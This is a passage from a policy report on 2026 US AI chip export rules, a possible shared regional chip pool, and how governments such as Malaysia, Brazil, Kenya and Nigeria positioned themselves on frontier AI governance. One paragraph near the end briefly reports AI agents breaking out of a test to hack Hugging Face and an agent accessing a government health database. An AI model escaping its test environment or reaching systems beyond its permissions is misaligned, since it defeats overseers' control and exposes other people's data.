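The newer rule therefore relies more on threats. Singapore's experience suggests that cooperation may not even protect a country from new restrictions. Tang reports that Singaporean police helped US agents inspect Megaspeed's sites in June 2025, yet Singapore is one of the five countries.

The US government's conduct also gives these governments reason to doubt that security is its only motive. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) also lets companies apply to sell some advanced chips to China itself. Among other conditions, shipments must stay below half of US sales of the same product, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users.

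The security argument for exempting American companies is that US authorities can more easily inspect and punish them. The exemption also helps these companies commercially. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the government wants to promote American technology worldwide as well as protect it.

### Malaysia complied and set a limit

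Malaysia had begun to tighten its own controls before the rule came out. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to re-export powerful American AI chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres, including their use of such chips. This is a fairly strong form of compute governance, and it came from a country that expected to lose access.

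The expectation of US action was already disrupting financing for Malaysian data centres. Three days before the rule, Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, cited banking executives who said that about half of all financing deals for new data centres in the country had stalled.

After the rule was issued, Johari told data centres to comply. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that he planned to inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements once Washington had clarified them. But he said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips illegally, and he wanted to see shipping documents before accusing anyone.

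On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities, three of them listed under Malaysia. One of the three, Speedmatrix, had run Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese company Alibaba, according to a New York Times report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). In response, the Malaysian government had its investment agency tell data centres not to host the seven entities, lease them space or provide them with services.

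A week later, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted American conditions on American companies but rejected any that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Anwar said the US condition required chips made by American companies in Malaysia to go only to the United States. The rule mainly controls chips entering Malaysia and its data centres, so he may have been describing a separate demand from trade talks.

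By 6 December Anwar was calling the restrictions "quite worrying", with tens of thousands of jobs possibly at stake. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that he was negotiating with Washington, had begun working with Singapore and wanted Southeast Asian countries to take a common position. Less is known about how Indonesia and Thailand responded.

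Malaysia has much to lose from a break with the United States, its largest foreign investor. Mustaffa reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. China is also a major investor, which helps explain why Anwar would not go further.

Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, is the obvious alternative supplier, but buying from it carries risks. In May 2025, a week after Washington dropped the diffusion rule, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei AI chips by 2026. The United States had just warned companies about the legal risks of using such chips, and the minister's office withdrew the statement the next day. Neither Malaysia nor Brazil is known to have responded to the November rule by ordering from Huawei.

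### Brazil had less to answer for

Evidence against Brazil is much harder to find. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, points out that the rule names no Brazilian company involved in diversion and gives no evidence of specific cases there. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the real reason is a project at the port of Pecém in Ceará state. Souza, in *Data center no Brasil*, likewise points to a data centre in Ceará for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

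If ByteDance is the reason, a licence requirement for all of Brazil is poorly targeted. The worldwide control on remote access already covers ByteDance if it uses the chips to train advanced models. If it uses them only to choose videos for TikTok users, the rule exempts that use from this control as a commercial recommender system.

The restriction may affect Brazil's own plans more. Its National Laboratory for Scientific Computing is planning a supercomputer as part of an expansion costing about 1 billion reais, and may need American approval for the chips. Queiroz also notes that a Brazilian company building a data centre could need a licence when an American competitor nearby would not.

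Brazil's first public response was cautious. *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reports that the government was assessing the impact. A week later, Brazil asked the World Trade Organization to investigate the United States, but the complaint was about tariffs, according to *Governo Trump restringe venda de chips e ataca agronegócio do Brasil* (Galão, 2026). Trump had also told the Philippines to stop buying Brazilian food. These other disputes would make it hard to attribute any later Brazilian vote on AI to the chip rule.

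### Compliance and support

Malaysia tightened its controls on chips while continuing to object to US restrictions, which is evidence against the claim that such restrictions make governments refuse to police chips. The comparison is imperfect, because Washington chose these five countries for their supposed risk of diversion, and Malaysia was under pressure to act whether or not it faced a licence requirement.

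Obeying a powerful supplier is also different from supporting an international agreement. Malaysia might drop its monitoring plans if it found another source of equally good chips, or if Washington stopped checking. Passing the law and continuing to enforce it after the United States lifted the licence requirement would be stronger evidence of support. So far, the rule has led to more enforcement and a search for allies in bargaining with Washington, but it has been in force for less than three weeks.

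### Do compute limits lock in underdevelopment?

*The LLM Mirage* objects that thresholds based on computing power can lock in underdevelopment, because countries that bought their chips early keep them while those that develop later have to ask permission.

The diffusion rule capped chip imports at the same level for every middle-tier country, regardless of population. India could have imported one chip for every 29,000 people and Lithuania one for every 58. The American company xAI already had around 200,000 AI chips at one site in 2025. India could have raised its total through trusted companies, but only on terms the US government set.

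The November rule has no such cap. It would affect development through ownership, since American companies can build in the five countries without the licences that local companies need. Malaysia or Brazil could end up with plenty of data centres but little control over them. This would matter more to a government that wants a system nobody abroad can switch off than to a hospital renting computing power.

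Defenders of the controls can reply that chips are being diverted, citing the $160 million smuggling case and the Megaspeed investigations. If the US government waited for proof before restricting sales, the chips could be in China by the time it acted. But some of the evidence concerns remote rental, which American officials had treated as legal for years. Morrison Foerster calls the government's new claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal "contestable".

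The reply is strongest for Singapore and Malaysia, where there are investigations, and weakest for Brazil. It justifies checks on shipments and customers better than it justifies easier terms for American companies, since a local company with good records could pass the same checks. Much now depends on how quickly licences arrive. A public laboratory that gets its chips after two months has lost little, but the objection will look much stronger if officials argue for two years, as they did over a Cray supercomputer for India.

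### What a shared pool of chips could do

The regional pools of chips proposed at the Bridgetown summit would give small countries some computing power of their own. Nobody seems to have published a size or budget for them, so the table compares three possible sizes. The estimates are based on H100s that cost $50,000 each, including servers, networking and a building, and run at 40% of their rated speed. The last column shows how long the whole pool would take to train a model using 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

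| Chips | Cost to build | Power needed | Copies of Kimi K3 it could hold | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5 million | 0.15 megawatts | 5 | 8 years |
| 1,000 | $50 million | 1.5 megawatts | 55 | 10 months |
| 10,000 | $500 million | 15 megawatts | 555 | 1 month |

A region could use a pool of 1,000 chips to run open-weight models, adapt them to local languages and test them. The pool would not make the region competitive in frontier development, because the largest American clusters have hundreds of times as many chips.

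The cost is manageable if enough countries share it. Suppose the 15 full members of the Caribbean Community bought 1,000 chips and replaced them after five years. With electricity at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour and $2 million a year for staff, the pool would cost about $15 million a year, or $1 million per member. If members could rent similar chips for $2.50 an hour each, owning them would be cheaper only if the chips were in use at least 70% of the time. This is a good argument for sharing, because one small country would struggle to find that much work for them.

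Members would also have to agree on who decides how the chips are used. One model is Europe's LUMI supercomputer in Finland, where half of the capacity goes to a joint European body and the countries that helped pay for it divide the other half according to their contributions. A Caribbean version would be fair to the countries that pay but might leave Haiti with almost nothing. Equal shares would help the poorest members more, though the richer ones might then refuse to pay. The host government would have extra power in any arrangement because it could seize the building or cut off the electricity.

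American export rules would limit these choices. Barbados is not one of the five countries, but a Southeast Asian pool in Malaysia would need licences unless a US company owned it. US ownership would leave members with less control. The remote-access rule could affect an African pool, because the countries under US arms embargoes have long included the Democratic Republic of Congo, Somalia and Sudan. Their companies would probably use far fewer than 760 chips, but the operator would still have to check who its customers are.

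Use of a shared pool of chips would be fairly easy to monitor. A single operator would already record who used how many chips and for how long, so inspectors would not have to search dozens of ministries and universities. In a pool of 1,000 chips, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take up the whole system for ten months, making it impossible to hide from other members. In a pool of 10,000, the same run could finish in a month, so the operator would need to approve large jobs in advance.

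Counting chip-hours is much less useful against misuse of existing models. A user could run Kimi K3 for an afternoon to look for flaws in a bank's software, and the records would not show what the model was used for. Inspecting what users run would catch more misuse but could expose medical records or state secrets to the operator. Members might accept identity checks and limits on large jobs more readily than inspection of everything they run.

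A shared pool of chips would also give members something to lose by breaking an agreement, since the operator could suspend their access. But small Caribbean states have few chips to police, so their cooperation matters less to compute governance than Malaysia's. Malaysia approved about $30 billion of data centre and cloud investment in nine months, roughly 600 times the cost of a 1,000-chip pool, so it would want reliable licences for its own companies far more than access to a pool.

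## What governments have said and signed on controlling frontier AI

The November chip rule is too recent to have affected many votes. But governments made speeches and signed statements about AI throughout 2026, and these cover far more countries than the five singled out by the rule. The signatures are limited evidence because none of the statements on AI safety obliged a government to spend money, admit inspectors or give up chips. They show that a government was willing to back an idea in public, though some governments that didn't sign may simply not have been asked.

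### Positions before and just after the restrictions

Support for international work on AI was already broad in February 2026, two months before Anthropic launched Mythos Preview. The UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members of its scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against. That month, about 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of an AI summit in New Delhi. The declaration was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and its commitments were voluntary.

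Demands for access were even older. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, notes that the General Assembly linked AI governance to the digital divide in March 2024 and adopted a separate resolution on building AI capacity that July. So a government that asked for access in late 2026 was not necessarily reacting to the restrictions.

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva in early July, soon after the United States lifted its June order. The planned themes, listed on the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, included safety as well as access to computing power and open models. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, then published a summary of the meeting. Governments did not negotiate the summary and are not bound by it, so it is weak evidence of what any one of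 them would accept.

TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that the United States warned at the meeting that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries.

Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion of AI, according to allAfrica. He presumably meant specialised talks, since the General Assembly had already adopted several resolutions on AI. If he was roughly right, more than half of the UN's members had little record on AI policy before the restrictions, which makes it hard to tell whether their views changed.

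### China's organisation and its offer

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in July 2025, but TNW reports that no country formally announced its membership until the signing ceremony a year later. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), SESEC, a European project that monitors standards policy in China, lists the 29 countries that signed on 16 July and eight more that followed within weeks.

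| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed later in July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
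| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The list appears to be accurate. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) names the same founders except Pakistan, and *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) confirms that Pakistan's foreign minister signed. By November there were 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (EconoTimes, 2026).

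The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) explains that members must try to reach consensus, but that if they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. Two-thirds of all members must attend. With three members, China and one other country could therefore take the first decisions, before Brazil or South Africa had a vote. If all 38 founders ratified, a decision would need at least 18 votes, so China would need at least 17 allies.

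WAICO's priorities are to train people and share research, to match countries that need AI with suppliers, and to support the UN's work. Its functions also include harmonising technical standards, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states. China separately promised 5,000 training places over five years, centres for applying AI in several developing regions, and wider access to Mazu, its AI system for weather warnings.

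The training offer is small: if China divided every place equally among the other 37 founders, each would get about 27 a year. That could make a real difference to a weather service in Lesotho, but not to Indonesia's whole civil service. None of these promises guarantees a member a particular model, and non-members can also use open-source models, so the offer as a whole improves a country's outside option mainly through training and equipment.

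Joining WAICO also doesn't stop a country from signing other agreements. Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, called it "not necessarily at odds" with the US-led Pax Silica, Starr reports. Russia joined for a different reason, as its deputy prime minister hoped to promote Russian AI abroad.

The June order probably helped China win signatures. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 17 June, five days after the order, China's foreign minister invited all countries to join its new AI organisation while the G7 was discussing access to American models for "trusted partners". But China had proposed the organisation nearly a year earlier, and the signing coincided with its annual AI conference. Russia was among the founders, and American developers had already refused to serve it for years. China's Ministry of Foreign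 Affairs reports that around 80 countries and international organisations sent senior representatives to the conference's main meeting, so many attended without signing.

### The Finnish and Norwegian appeal

On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a much more specific appeal on safety. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

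- Companies should accept mandatory testing before release and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should agree on common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and call countries together when models reach dangerous levels of ability.

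The last request comes closest to a nonproliferation-style agreement, because verification could eventually involve inspections. But signatories promised only to explore the idea and could still refuse inspectors later.

The signatories also wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". A developer could claim to meet this condition by sharing security patches or medical discoveries while keeping the model itself restricted. The request for trusted evaluation in every region is more useful to an excluded government, which could use it to justify demanding access for testers.

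Twenty-two leaders backed the Call at its launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Five of the 20 were developing countries: Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye. None of the five was on the June list of countries with Mythos users. By 20 November, 32 states had backed the Call, according to Global Issues, which does not name the twelve that joined after the launch.

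Kenya and South Africa are the most informative cases. Neither had known access to Mythos and both had joined WAICO, yet they endorsed mandatory testing and an institution that could verify compliance. This fits better with the idea that exclusion changes the terms governments ask for than with the claim that it makes them refuse safety rules.

But the Call doesn't show how much the access clause mattered, because nobody offered Kenya a version without it. Signatories of the Paris declaration also call for AI that is "widely available to all" in the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, so their support doesn't show whether they would have refused a declaration that didn't mention access.

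### What leaders told the General Assembly

Leaders mentioned AI in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly's high-level week in late September, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The increase shows how much attention AI now gets, but leaders can mention AI to praise it, warn about it or ask for money.

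*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the positions of eleven governments outside China and the Western AI powers. Several wanted a say in the rules. Mottley argued for "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, and the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo wanted the same for Africa and linked it to the continent's minerals. These demands imply that there should be rules. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, went further and called for a UN convention on AI.

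Pakistan came closest to describing the problem of gated access. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took proposals to slow frontier development seriously but told the Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He worried that a slowdown would let a few countries or companies control the technology, so he made Pakistan's support conditional. A plan that slowed new models while widening access to existing ones might satisfy him.

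India said each country has the right to develop "its own models" and to deploy AI according to its national goals. This position is compatible with common tests, which India's technology minister had already called practical, but harder to reconcile with a limit on frontier development. India was the only developing country with known access to Mythos in June, so its wish for independence may come more from its size and ambitions than from exclusion.

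Nigeria was more sceptical of rules based on risk. Vice President Kashim Shettima, reading a statement from President Bola Tinubu, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He accepted that AI could be used to wage war but stressed its value for health care, schools and farming. His complaint was about fear of AI rather than restricted access to it.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, also opposed regulating AI in advance because he thought it would give governments power over what people can create. Argentina belongs to Pax Silica and offers tax incentives to AI companies. Better access to models would probably not change Milei's view of regulation.

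None of the short passages that Jahangir and Hendrix quote mentions Mythos or the June order, though other parts of the speeches may. Still, a government that was very angry about being cut off in June could have used its most prominent speech of the year to say so.

The Security Council's meeting on 23 September was its first devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries should not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). She also objected to these countries receiving standards they had done little to write. Access to Mythos would not address her complaint, because a Congolese bank that used the model would still be using technology designed elsewhere, under rules set by others.

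At the Council, the United States, which has better access to frontier models than any other country, raised the main objection to international control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### The Bridgetown summit

About 150 people were due to take part in the Bridgetown summit of 23 November, in person or remotely. According to Global Issues, the organisers planned no negotiated text, so the summit did not produce a list of governments that had accepted or rejected particular rules. Guterres wanted member states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks. His technology envoy, Gill, described the proposal as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or regulation.

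Access and safety were both on the agenda. One session covered access, inclusion and languages, and the summit ended with a call for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua. Participants also wanted frontier models kept under human control, so they do not seem to have thought they had to choose between access and safety.

In her answer about a "kill switch", Mottley said she wanted the power to cut off a model to be "a condition of the sale". The June order had shown that Washington could stop foreigners from using a model. Mottley had a different worry, that Barbados might be unable to stop one. Wider access would make her concern more urgent, because a bank or port that depends on a foreign model has more to lose if the model goes wrong. A small country could therefore want both more access and stricter control.

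### Fifteen countries compared

The table puts these positions next to each country's access to models and chips. "Mythos users" refers to the June list. The chip column shows which countries face a new licence requirement under the November rule. Pakistan, Kazakhstan and the Democratic Republic of Congo are not among them, but US rules from 2023 already required licences to send them the most advanced chips. A "no" under the Call means the country was not among the first signatories.

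| Country | Mythos users | New chip licence | Signed the Call at launch | In WAICO | Position or action in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | None known | No | No | No | Opposes regulation in advance |
| Bangladesh | None known | No | No | No | Wants technology transfer and affordable access |
| Barbados | None known | No | No | No | Wants every state to shape the rules |
| Brazil | None known | Yes | No | Yes | Is assessing the effect of the chip rule |
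| DR Congo | None known | No | No | No | Supports the UN Dialogue and a fund for AI capacity |
| India | A few | No | No | No | Claims the right to develop its own models |
| Indonesia | None known | Yes | No | Yes | Sees WAICO as compatible with Pax Silica |
| Kazakhstan | None known | No | Yes | Yes | Also belongs to Pax Silica |
| Kenya | None known | No | Yes | Yes | Works with other countries on joint testing |
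| Malaysia | None known | Yes | No | Yes | Enforces US chip rules but rejects limits on Chinese investors |
| Nigeria | None known | No | No | No | Rejects "paranoia" about AI |
| Pakistan | None known | No | No | Yes | Accepts pacing without "gatekeeping" |
| Sierra Leone | None known | No | No | No | Signed the Paris declaration |
| South Africa | None known | No | Yes | Yes | Wants an African role in writing the rules |
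| Türkiye | None known | No | Yes | No | Wants a UN convention on AI |

Most of these countries are in the table because they took a public position, so they are not a random sample, and governments that stayed silent are missing.

Four of the fourteen countries without known Mythos users signed the Call at launch, and India, the one country with access, did not. This is the opposite of what the exclusion hypothesis predicts, but one country with access is too few to establish a pattern. Access varies too little among developing countries to explain why Kenya signed and Nigeria didn't.

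Comparing only rich countries is slightly better. Of the 14 rich countries known to have access from the June list, five (36%) signed the Call at launch: Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain. Of roughly 50 other rich countries, excluding the United States, ten (about 20%) signed. With so few countries, a difference this large could easily arise by chance. Anthropic had also chosen partners in countries with important software companies and banks, and the governments of those countries probably already paid more attention to AI. The Call's origin matters too, since Denmark, Estonia, Iceland and Latvia, all close neighbours of Finland or Norway, signed without being on the list.

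The chip column can't explain the signatures, because the November rule came after both the Call and the founding of WAICO. Of the five countries named in the rule, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia had joined WAICO before the United States imposed the new licence requirement. Singapore and Thailand had not joined, and Singapore had signed the Call.

The table also shows why the Global South is hard to treat as a bloc. Cai and Guan divide it into four groups by what countries can do and what they want from AI governance. Most African countries put development first, while ASEAN, in Southeast Asia, tries to balance rival sets of rules. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want to shape their own rules, and small island states in the Pacific and Caribbean mostly work within frameworks set by others.

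These groups help describe needs but do not predict who signed the Call. Kenya and South Africa signed while Nigeria did not, although all three are in the African Union. The United Arab Emirates signed at launch, but India and Brazil did not. Barbados belongs to the group that supposedly relies on outside frameworks, yet it hosted a summit and asked for the power to switch off foreign models.

Cai and Guan expect developing countries to cooperate on particular issues, such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages, without forming a single bloc. The September speeches fit this prediction fairly well. Nigeria and Kenya spoke very differently about risk, but both could support Bangladesh's request for affordable technology.

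### Other reasons to sign or refuse

The absence of the United States and China from an agreement gives other governments a reason not to join. Both endorsed the Delhi declaration, which attracted about 90 countries and organisations. Neither was among the first signatories of the Call, which 32 states had signed by November. But the Delhi declaration asked for much less and came at the end of a large summit, so the difference in numbers may have had little to do with the two powers, and the 32 states were willing to act without waiting for them. The Center on International Cooperation also describes a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents. If the two prefer to settle such matters between themselves, smaller countries may see wider agreements as their only chance to take part.

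Alignment with China could explain why some governments ignored the Call, an appeal from two Nordic countries. Cuba, Iran and Belarus would probably have ignored it even with full access to American models. But alignment doesn't explain the pattern among developing countries as a whole, because WAICO members were not noticeably less willing to sign than the rest. Three of the roughly 35 developing countries that had joined WAICO by August signed at launch, compared with two of almost 100 others, though these numbers are tiny.

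Many governments care more about development. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres in Africa, less than 6% of the number in the United States. A minister whose country lacks reliable electricity might give the same speech about schools and hospitals whether or not Anthropic had restricted Mythos. In the written consultations before the July Dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building first.

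Distrust of outside rules also predates the limits on access to frontier models. Wagner warned at the Security Council against repeating the economic imbalances of earlier decades, and Brazil objected to the unequal Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for thirty years before joining it. Distrust fits Nigeria less well as an explanation, because most Nigerians in Pew's 2025 survey trusted the United States to regulate AI. Public trust doesn't determine what a government says, but it makes hostility to American rules a less likely reason for Shettima's speech.

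Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If a government held back because it was excluded, a guaranteed date for access should help. If its main concern is development, money for electricity or training would do more. A government that distrusts the rule-makers might want votes in the organisation that writes the rules, even if it never uses the restricted model.

### What a comparison around June 2026 can show

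The obvious test is to compare what governments said before and after June 2026. But support can rise in excluded countries even if exclusion reduces it. Suppose that 40% of excluded governments supported common testing in 2025 and 50% did so in late 2026, while support among governments with access rose from 60% to 80%. These figures are invented. Support would have grown by 10 points in the first group and 20 in the second, so exclusion might have reduced the increase by 10 points:

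estimated effect = (50 − 40) − (80 − 60) = −10 percentage points

Such a comparison needs a group that the restriction didn't affect. The June order provides none, because it applied to all foreign nationals. The expansion of Project Glasswing on 2 June is more useful, since it gave access to organisations in fifteen countries. A study could compare those countries with similar ones that were left out, such as Sweden with Denmark, or Canada with Norway. It would mainly show how the governments of rich countries react.

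Other events after June could have affected the two groups differently. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database. These incidents probably raised support for testing everywhere, but perhaps more in countries that had suffered an attack. WAICO's launch and the autumn trade disputes could also have changed what governments were willing to say.

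Comparing the Delhi declaration with the Call would be misleading, because a government could sincerely support voluntary cooperation in February and reject mandatory testing in September. Leaders' speeches to the General Assembly are more comparable, since nearly every member gives one each September. Readers who don't know which countries had access could go through the 2025 and 2026 speeches and record support for testing, demands for access and complaints about exclusion separately. Without separate categories, they might count a request for training as opposition to safety rules.

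Any reaction to such a short restriction could also have faded before September, since Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, almost three months before the speeches. Diplomatic letters and interviews with officials would be better evidence of what governments thought in June, though few letters are public and officials may misremember.

The next meetings could provide better data. The second Global Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and Switzerland will host another AI summit in Geneva that June. If the UN repeated its written consultation before the Dialogue, researchers could compare the same governments' answers to the same questions. They would learn more if the UN also asked each government whether it would support mandatory testing with guaranteed access for its own evaluators, and whether it would still support testing without that guarantee.
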